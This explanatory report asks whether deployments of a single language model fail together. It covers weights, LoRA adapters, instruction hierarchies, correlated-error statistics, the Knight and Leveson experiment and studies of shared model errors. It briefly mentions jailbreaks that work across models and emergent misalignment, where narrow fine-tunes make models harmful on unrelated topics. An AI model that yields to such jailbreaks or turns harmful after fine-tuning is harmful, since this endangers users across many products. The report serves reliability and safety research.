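# Do fine-tuning, personalization and system prompts make deployments of one AI model fail independently?

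## What differs between two deployments of the same model, and what stays the same?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed while people use the model. Few companies train leading models because it is so expensive, and each offers the same weights to many customers. A bank's support agent may run on the same model that a tutoring company uses to explain fractions. Each such use is a deployment, which consists of the weights and any extra training, instructions, stored memories and tools that the product adds. The provider is the company that trains and serves the model, and an operator is a business that builds a product on it.

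The bank's agent and the tutor look like different products to their users, but they may not fail independently. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than their separate rates would predict. A common cause is a single fault or change that raises the chance of failure in many deployments at once. Two products built on one model share something that could act as a common cause, and how much they share depends on which layer of the deployment a failure comes from.

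### From the weights to a single answer

A little notation helps. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the model's behavior as a probability of output *y* given input *x*. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, adds a change ΔΦ to the starting weights Φ₀. A deployment's answer is then a draw from

$$p_{\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi}(y \mid x)$$

The bank and the tutor share Φ₀. They can customize the model itself only through ΔΦ or *x*.

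Two stages of training produce Φ₀. In pretraining, the provider trains the model to predict text. Today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters and pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from Thinking Machines, an AI company that studies training methods. Later training uses much smaller datasets and turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the company's public rules for model behavior, describes several ways this stage can also introduce flaws. Training can inadvertently teach behavior that contradicts the rules, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in a new situation. Both products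 start from the same weights, including any such flaws.

Suppose the bank then fine-tunes the model on its old support chats, while the tutoring company leaves the weights unchanged. Everything else either company adds is text. The model receives the provider's instructions, the operator's system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), a pupil's stored profile and the conversation so far as one long input.

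| Layer | Who controls it | Whom one change reaches | Weights or input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Provider | Every deployment that runs on the resulting model | Weights |
| Provider's later training | Provider | Every deployment that moves to the new version | Weights |
| Fine-tune or adapter | Usually the operator | All users of that product | Weights |
| Provider's instructions | Provider | All users of the provider's own apps, sometimes operators' products too | Input |
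| Operator's system prompt | Operator | All users of that product | Input |
| Profile and memory | The user, within a feature that the provider or operator designs | One user | Input |
| Conversation | The user, plus any documents and tool results | One conversation | Input |
| Random sampling | Chance, within settings that the operator or provider chooses | One answer | Neither |

The row for memory describes something only partly separate for each pupil. What the tutor stores about a pupil concerns that pupil only, but the same software decides for everybody what to store and when to put it in front of the model. OpenAI counts custom instructions and memory, along with monitoring and policy enforcement, as features of the product rather than the model. A bug in one of those features could affect millions of people whose stored memories have nothing in common.

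Random sampling is the only layer that varies from answer to answer without anyone arranging it. For each next token, the model computes a list of probabilities, and the serving software draws from the list. Answers often vary even when the "temperature" is set to 0, which makes the software always take the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one of the Qwen3 models gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers varied because the server's load changed, and the number of requests that the hardware processes together affects the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. Even so, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as "New York City".

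Sampling gives each user a separate draw, but from probabilities that the weights and the input have already fixed. If a fault in the shared weights gives some dangerous answer a 5 percent probability in both the bank's agent and the tutor, chance determines which customers and pupils see it. The probability and the fault that causes it are the same in both products.

### What an adapter adds to the shared weights

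A neural network consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through them. Full fine-tuning updates all of these numbers, so each customer ends up with a complete private copy of the model. The usual cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains a small correction to it, the adapter:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ is a *d* × *k* matrix, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, so their product BA is the same size as W₀ and can be added to it. The rank *r* is small, and it limits the correction to at most *r* independent directions. For an incoming signal *x* (here a list of numbers inside the network, not the whole input text), the layer computes W₀*x* + BA*x*. W₀ is the same for every customer, while B and A are specific to each one. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the shared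 one when training begins.

In GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model from 2020 that Hu and colleagues used as their large example, a square attention matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds 150,994,944 numbers. At rank 4, B and A together hold 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 numbers, about 0.065 percent as many. They adapted only some of the matrices this way, so the file for one customized model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimate that a hundred customized models need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

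That saving affects how companies serve customized models. Thinking Machines describes a server that keeps many adapters in memory alongside one copy of the original weights, Φ₀, and generates answers for all of them in the same batch. So the bank's specially trained agent may run on the same copy of Φ₀ as a rival bank's.

An adapter can change a model's behavior more than the 0.065 percent figure suggests. In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, even a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning. This is partly because the training supplies little information relative to the adapter's size. A run of about 10,000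 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplies roughly 320,000 bits if each attempt yields one bit, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. Customization needs few parameters because it carries little information compared with pretraining, but that information can still matter a great deal to a user. Some fine-tunes on one narrow task have made models harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

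Models with equal test scores can also differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) split the weight matrices from each method into their main directions and found very different structures. Two operators could therefore train the same model on the same data, one with each method, and get products that perform alike even though their weights changed in different ways. That difference does not by itself show that the products would fail differently.

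Fine-tuning has been common. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the self-serve service it opened in August 2023. It is now closing that service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Operators can still train adapters on models with downloadable weights, but for many of OpenAI's customers, differences between deployments will increasingly have to come from the input.

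### Who writes the instructions

*Position is Power* (2025) describes a supply chain of prompts in which the model's developer takes precedence, then the company that deploys it, then the user. In its example, the developer asks the model to be a helpful assistant and the deployer asks it for healthy recipes.

OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a finer ranking. Root rules come first. They apply to all instances of the model, and no message can override them. Next come system-level rules, which only OpenAI can set and which may vary with the product or the user's age. Instructions from developers (called operators in this report) come third, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. The labels can be confusing because OpenAI reserves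 "system message" for its own text and calls the operator's system prompt a "developer message".

OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules, so a root rule works at least partly through the weights, and the bank cannot delete it with a prompt. If training has instilled the rule badly, the bank's and the tutor's deployments both have the same flaw. OpenAI also promises that personalization in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, will never override anything above the guideline level, which deliberately limits how far one user's assistant may differ from another's.

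Whether a provider's written instructions reach people depends on how they access the model. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps for its Claude models start every conversation with the company's own system prompt, which it revises from time to time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, those revisions do not apply to the Claude API, the interface through which operators connect their products. An edit to the prompt would therefore affect everyone who uses the apps, but not a bank and a tutor that had built on the API. The best-known case of such an edit going wrong is a change to the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A provider's instructions can sometimes reach API customers too. OpenAI may insert system messages into an operator's inputs, and it notes that developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

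Someone who compares two products from outside often cannot tell how much of their input is the same. Most providers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) keep their system prompts confidential, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026). Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt for each current model, but not the versions used in chats with web search turned on. People who build a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with their own instructions, write at the lowest level of the instruction hierarchy, below platform and developer text that they cannot inspect, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026).

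*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and found mostly operational instructions, with much less about values or refusals. A comparison with prompts that vendors had published themselves gave a similar result. Leaked prompts are not a random sample, and a bank's lawyers may insist on more caution than a typical vendor. But if the pattern holds for ordinary operators, the bank's prompt and the tutor's would differ mainly in tasks, formats and tools, and both would leave most judgments about harm to the provider's training.

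### Would different "personalities" be enough?

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda of more than 200 open questions. They trace it to what they call "foundationality", meaning that many deployed systems share similar or identical learned components because pretraining is so expensive. They cite jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety training, which often work on several different models. They suggest that making the systems sufficiently different from one another would be a natural protection against some correlated failures, but they leave open two questions about how to do it. The first is whether it would be enough to prompt each system with a different "personality" or set of ethical principles, which varies *x* in the notation above. The second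 is whether fine-tuning, which varies ΔΦ, could supply the diversity, perhaps with "quality-diversity" objectives, which reward a collection of solutions for being both good and unlike each other.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of groups of model-based agents, describes two sources of lost independence. Agents can pull each other toward one opinion as they talk, and the remedy for that lies in the rules of communication. They can also lose independence before any contact, because instances of one model share its prior, the leanings they bring to a question. The remedy for that lies in the model. The bank's agent and the tutor never communicate, so only the remedy in the model can help with them.

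With thousands of operators and millions of user profiles, one might expect customization to scatter errors across products and time. A failure generally needs a trigger as well as a tendency, and the two products rarely meet the same triggers. Customers ask about overdrafts, pupils ask about fractions, and an agent that can issue refunds can do damage that a tutor cannot. Different fine-tunes also change the weights in different ways. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, partly supports this expectation. Its agents call different mathematical methods, which produce different portfolios unless the methods are equivalent, regardless of the language model used.

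The opposite expectation is that customization changes little because the deployments share the same weights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that if current trends continue, many agents will run on a small number of similar models, creating correlated risks from shared failure modes, security holes and biases. *The Self Driving Portfolio* warns of the same problem in its own design. Where the language model does the judging, all 21 agents may err together, turning apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It recommends drawing the agents from several foundation models, but even that may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* evaluated more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60 percent of the time when both erred. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different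 architectures and providers. If separately trained models err alike this often, giving identical models different instructions might make their errors even less independent. However, this extrapolates from wrong answers on tests, and harmful failures in live products may behave differently.

Whether two deployments share a failure depends on where the failure originates. If the model is vulnerable to a particular jailbreak, and neither the bank's adapter nor the tutor's prompt removes that vulnerability, the same attack text works on both. If the vulnerability appears only when the model can issue refunds, the tutor, which can't issue them, is safe from it no matter how many weights the two deployments share.

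## How can one tell whether deployments fail independently?

People outside the provider can seldom trace a bad answer to the layer of the deployment that produced it. They can, however, count failures and see how often they coincide. Two deployments A and B fail independently if

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails})$$

If this holds, news that the bank's agent has failed gives no reason to expect the tutor to fail too. Suppose the agent fails on 10 percent of occasions and the tutor on 5 percent. Independence predicts that both fail on 0.5 percent. If all of the tutor's failures coincided with failures of the agent, both would fail on 5 percent of occasions, ten times as many, although each product's own failure rate would be the same as before. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use these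 figures to illustrate a general formula. For failure rates p₁ and p₂,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two products' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together, which requires equal failure rates. At rates of 10 and 5 percent, ρ is at most about 0.69, so a correlation that looks moderate may be the largest possible.

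Anyone applying this to the bank and the tutor first has to decide what counts as an occasion, since their customers never ask the same question. An auditor could send both products the same test prompts and count the prompts on which both fail, or count the days in a year on which both fail. A jailbreak that works on both products would show up in the first count, and a faulty update that reached both on the same day would show up in the second. Two deployments can therefore look independent by one count and closely linked by the other.

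### From two deployments to a thousand

Let each of N deployments fail with probability *p* in a given period, and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. The expected number of failures is N*p* whatever ρ is. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, depends heavily on ρ:

$$\text{Variance} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

If each of N deployments fails with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have correlation ρ, then the variance of the number of failures is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for each deployment and ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. A thousand deployments form almost a million such pairs, so even a small positive correlation can make the pairs add more variance than the individual deployments do.

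With N = 1,000 and *p* = 0.01, an average of ten deployments fail per period. If ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about 3, and most periods have between 4 and 16 failures. If ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. Because the count can't drop below zero, this means that many periods have few or no failures and a few periods have far more than ten.

Dividing N by the bracketed term gives the effective number of independent deployments:

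$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At ρ = 0.1, observing the 1,000 deployments gives about as much information about the average failure rate as observing 10 independent ones. Adding more deployments hardly helps, because the effective number of independent deployments can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

The formula comes from survey statistics, and researchers now apply it to panels of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about two effective votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for raw errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. For a mixture of very reliable and very unreliable deployments, it is an approximation.

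### How an average can hide a common cause

Now suppose that each deployment has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in 99 periods out of 100. In the remaining period, perhaps because the provider has released a faulty update, the chance is 90.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent:

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.901 = 0.01$$

In an ordinary period about one deployment in the thousand fails. In the bad period about 900 do.

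Within any single period, these deployments fail independently, each with its own draw. All of the correlation comes from changes in the probability that they share. If *q* is the failure probability in a given period, then

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.008019}{0.0099} = 0.81$$

The tutor's average failure rate is 1 percent, but in periods when the bank's agent fails, it is 81 percent. The effective number of deployments is about 1.2.

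An auditor who watched 100 periods, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being bad, would have a 37 percent chance of never seeing a bad one. An auditor who saw none would wrongly report a failure rate of 0.1 percent and no correlation.

Even a correct value of ρ does not determine the worst case. All four patterns below have an average failure rate of 1 percent, and the middle two also have the same ρ.

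| Pattern of failure among 1,000 deployments | ρ | Failures in the worst kind of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of failure in every period | 0 | About 10 |
| 10.9% chance in about one period in 11, none otherwise | 0.1 | About 109 |
| Certain failure in about one period in 1,000, 0.9% chance otherwise | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 90.1% chance in one period in 100, 0.1% chance otherwise | 0.81 | About 901 |

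A regulator would probably care a great deal about the difference between the second and third rows, but neither the average nor ρ shows it. Detecting it requires the whole distribution of failures per period, including periods too rare to appear in a short record.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong at once, and the system can be far more reliable than any single version. Engineers used pairs of separately written programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.

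In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults in all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

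Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shared teachers do not explain the joint failures, since the common faults found in a first analysis all involved programs from both universities.

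About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Other faults show that counting coincident failures is an imperfect way to find common causes, because programs that share a fault may seldom fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times. Programs also failed together without sharing a fault. *A Reply to the Criticisms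 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs.

Advocates of N-version programming at UCLA argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their average program failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs, and that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also rejected independence. I find no strong reason in the critics' published figures to doubt the result, but the experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson left open whether the result would extend to other programs.

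### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Why would people who never spoke to each other write programs that fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had a simple answer. Imagine every program that competent programmers might write for a given task, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. Some inputs have a higher θ than others. If one picks two programs at random and runs both on a random input, then

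$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{mean of } \theta)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

If deployments failed independently, the second term would be zero. That happens only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. In each trial, the two conditions are equally likely, and both coins are tossed under the same one. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25 percent of trials. The true figure is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 26 percent. The excess comes only from the varying condition, since neither coin is defective or affects the other.

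Even one percentage point has a large effect when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A system of five programs that decides by majority vote then fails about a hundred times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently, the system would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often.

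The equation is the same one that gave ρ = 0.81 for the faulty update, with inputs in place of periods, which makes it hard to infer a common cause from a correlation. The bank's agent and the tutor might both get a long compound-interest calculation wrong because their shared weights contain a flaw, or because the calculation is hard and most models get it wrong. The correlation could be the same in both cases, but the remedy would differ. Moving one product to another provider's model might help if the weights are flawed, but would do little if every model gets the calculation wrong. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of joint failure varies from input to input, so they worked with the whole distribution of θ.

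### Three ways to measure joint failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were concerned with people whom every automated system fails, such as a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. Their homogenization ratio divides the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate that independence predicts:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

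An H of 1 is what independence would give, and a higher H means that the systems fail the same people more often than chance would. Suppose two systems each fail two people out of four. If they fail the same two, the observed rate is 0.5, the expected rate is 0.25 and H is 2. If they fail different people, H is 0. For two deployments in the faulty-update example, counting periods instead of people, H is about 81.

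The ratio is easy to read, but its maximum depends on the failure rates. It can't exceed 2 for two systems that each fail half the time, but it can reach 100 for two that each fail 1 percent of the time. It also counts only cases in which every system fails. Applied to all 1,000 deployments at once, it would not count a period in which 900 failed, so it suits pairs and small groups better. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when few people experience failure from every system, a handful of cases can change the result.

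A second measure descends directly from the 1986 experiment. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare pairs of programs that language models have written. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, and the failures fall on tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. The exact distribution is the hypergeometric, which also describes drawing cards from a deck without putting them back. The Z score is the gap between the observed overlap *O* and the expected one, in standard deviations:

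$$Z = \frac{O - F_1F_2/T}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_1F_2(T-F_1)(T-F_2)}{T^2(T-1)}}}$$

If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests, we would expect one shared failure by chance. If they share four, Z is about 3.3, which would be very surprising if they failed independently. With ten times as many tests and ten times as many failures of each kind, Z rises to about 10.5, but the correlation ρ is 0.33 in both cases. Z measures the strength of the evidence for dependence, so it grows with the number of tests even if the dependence does not. Knight and Leveson's similar statistic was above 100 partly because they ran a million tests. The tenfold excess of shared failures is a better guide to the size of the effect.

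The Z score also assumes that all tests are equally hard. They are not, so Nogueira and colleagues analyze ordinary tests separately from edge cases such as the largest permitted input. This removes some of the effect of difficulty, but difficulty still varies within each group.

The third measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* calculates this rate on two leaderboards. On the one where the figure was 60 percent, each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33 percent. On the other, where most questions had ten options, random choice would give 12.7 percent.

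That baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Exam writers try to include a wrong option that looks right, and two models that both choose it need not share any fault. The measure also doesn't reflect how often the models fail together. Two models could each err on 10 percent of questions, both err on 1 percent as independence predicts, and still choose the same wrong option every time they both err. The measure has little use where failure takes only one form. If failing means complying with a dangerous request, any two deployments that fail on the same request agree automatically.

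*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) discusses an older measure, error consistency, which has the reverse problem. Error consistency adjusts for accuracy, because two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will agree on at least 81 percent of questions just by both being right. But it records only whether each model was right or wrong, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score for similarity. The paper's own measure solves that problem by comparing the probabilities that the models assign to each option. However, its estimate of chance agreement assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option can inflate this measure too.

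Except in special cases, researchers need to know which answers are wrong before they can count shared failures, and operators of live products often don't know. Two deployments that agree may both be right or both be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. They ask two models about each of two opposite claims separately, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error, and nobody has to check the arithmetic to know it. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. The method then shows a shared error rate of at least 6 percent, while the real rate is 10 percent. The remaining shared errors can look just like correct answers. Models that rarely contradict themselves can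 therefore pass this check almost every time and still share many errors.

Independence is even harder to test when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Suppose two deployments each fail on one prompt in a million. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on one prompt in a trillion. But even if they always failed together, a tester who tried a million prompts would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no joint failure.

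### Is it a hard question or a shared fault?

Difficulty is the most serious complication for deployments of a single model, and correcting for it can go wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed two large sets of test results, one with 72 language models and the other with 451. They used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

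$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Any agreement left after fitting this equation counts as excess correlation. The models looked strongly correlated when the researchers kept dᵢ the same for all questions, but the correlations shrank a great deal when they let it vary, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

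That may not mean the models were nearly independent, because the method can miss correlation among similar models. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the equation using only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, and the correlation among them almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. With only similar models in the data, the method had treated the questions they all got wrong as very hard. Likewise, 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes seemed uncorrelated until the researchers added other kinds of program.

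A thousand deployments of one model are an extreme version of such a group. If they all fail on the same prompt because of a flaw in the shared weights, a method that estimates difficulty from those deployments alone will rate the prompt as hard and detect little or no excess correlation. Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of joint failures, some set of hidden factors can make the failures look independent, so better statistics alone cannot determine whether they are. They advise researchers to choose a varied set of models, decide on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement to expect, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

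An auditor can send the prompts on which both the bank's and the tutor's products fail to models from other providers. If those models succeed, difficulty is a poor explanation and a shared fault becomes more likely. If they also fail, the result is ambiguous, since separately trained models may have picked up the same flaw from similar data. Changing one layer at a time gives stronger evidence. To test a provider's update, an auditor can run the same prompts on both products before and after it, keeping the operators' instructions and tools unchanged and repeating each prompt enough times to average out random sampling. If the failures appear in both products only after the update, the update is the likely common cause, because the prompts were no harder than before.

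## Do models adapted from the same weights make the same mistakes?

More than a hundred Stanford researchers argued in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) that every adapted model inherits the flaws of the model it came from, so a widely used model becomes a single point of failure. They gave this as a reason for caution and did not test it. Weaknesses in a starting model do often carry over to its fine-tuned versions. But adaptation can also hide a flaw or make it worse, so only measurement can show how often adapted models fail together.

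### The first test

Bommasani and colleagues tested this in 2022 using their homogenization ratio, which is how often all systems fail the same person divided by how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. They expected the ratio to be higher for systems that shared more components.

Their image experiments used CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of pictures and text. They built one classifier to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to detect necklaces, and made this pair in three ways. Probing freezes CLIP's weights and trains only a simple classifier on the features CLIP computes. Fine-tuning updates all the weights. For the third pair, they trained networks of the same design on the celebrity photographs, starting from random weights.

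Probing produced more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning, as expected. But the models trained from scratch, which shared no foundation model, had the most homogeneous failures. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the other two pairs from learning them. If so, shared training data made the failures overlap more than shared weights did. Similarly, in their experiments with credit and census records, models trained on exactly the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source, even though the error rates were nearly identical.

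For text, the researchers adapted RoBERTa, an earlier language model, to four classification tasks, including film reviews and hate speech. They also tested BitFit, a method that trains only the biases, which are constants added at each layer of the network. BitFit leaves 99.92 percent of the original parameters unchanged, while full fine-tuning leaves none. If sharing more parameters made failures more homogeneous, BitFit's failures should have been almost as homogeneous as probing's. They were about as homogeneous as those from full fine-tuning, and only probing's were clearly more so.

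The number of parameters two models share is therefore a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes. For a LoRA adapter, that number isn't well defined. The server can store the bank's correction BA separately, which leaves every number in W₀ unchanged, or add BA into W₀, which changes almost every number in that matrix. The model gives the same answers either way, apart from rounding.

Film reviews and news articles don't describe the same people, so Bommasani and colleagues sorted the texts by gender and checked whether all four classifiers tended to fail the same gender. This is a further weakness of the text result, because two classifiers could fail the same gender without ever making a mistake on the same text.

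### Swapping the starting model

Insurers have an interest in whether claims will arrive together. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, fine-tuned eight language models on each of four tasks. The tasks were judging the sentiment of financial news, judging the sentiment of finance-related tweets, recognizing emotions in tweets, and sorting news articles by subject. For each task, they recorded how the error rate varied across the starting models.

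The error rates on the first three tasks rose and fell together, so a starting model that did badly on financial news tended to do badly on emotions too. The error rates on news sorting tracked the others less closely, which Li and colleagues attribute to it being a different kind of task. By that reasoning, if two banks and a tutoring company fine-tuned the same model, the banks' error rates would track each other more closely than they would track the tutoring company's.

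However, these correlations are between overall error rates, not between mistakes on particular inputs. Suppose the bank's fine-tune fails on 10 percent of inputs when it starts from one model and 20 percent when it starts from another, while the tutor fails on 4 and 8 percent. Both error rates double, but on either starting model the two products could still fail independently. The experiment does suggest that both products might get worse at once if a provider replaced a good model with a worse one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only eight starting models.

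The same study also fine-tuned the eight models, which started from different weights, on the same financial news. An input-by-input comparison found widespread correlations between their errors. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similar architecture of language models, but ambiguous headlines that are hard for any model could also explain it.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

Public leaderboards allow a much larger comparison, because they record how hundreds of models answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses two of them. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The average was 42 percent on the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

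The researchers estimated how this agreement varied with each characteristic of the models, holding the others fixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy and size, from different companies and with different architectures, agreed on about 40 percent of their joint errors. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a company added 6.6. On HELM, where the architectures of many models are secret, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered far more there, and two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed almost 14 points more often.

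Models with the same architecture share a design but can have entirely separate weights, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a common starting model. A closer test is one pair on HELM, a Llama 3.2 model that accepts images and the text-only Llama 3.1 model Meta based it on. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, compared with the average of 60 percent. But this is a single pair, and adding vision may change a model's answers to text questions less than a bank's fine-tune would.

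A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, agreed even more often, giving the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An operator who buys from two companies to spread the risk may have no way to check how closely the models are related.

Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to use the internal activity of 15 models from five families to classify claims as true or false. The probes' errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models in the same family and 0.26 for two in different families. But the share of false claims that both probes classified as true was similar, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With a second kind of probe, the share was slightly lower within families, at 8.4 percent, than across them,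 at 8.9 percent.

The formula for joint failure explains why a lower correlation helped so little. If two models each fail 10 percent of the time, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint failures from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving each model's failure rate while keeping ρ at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.0 percent. An operator who switches to a less closely related model could therefore have more joint failures if that model is less accurate.

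### Models that share no weights

Agreement between related models is hard to interpret without a comparison to agreement between unrelated models, which appears to be rising. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers in its group, to keep direct copying from affecting the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

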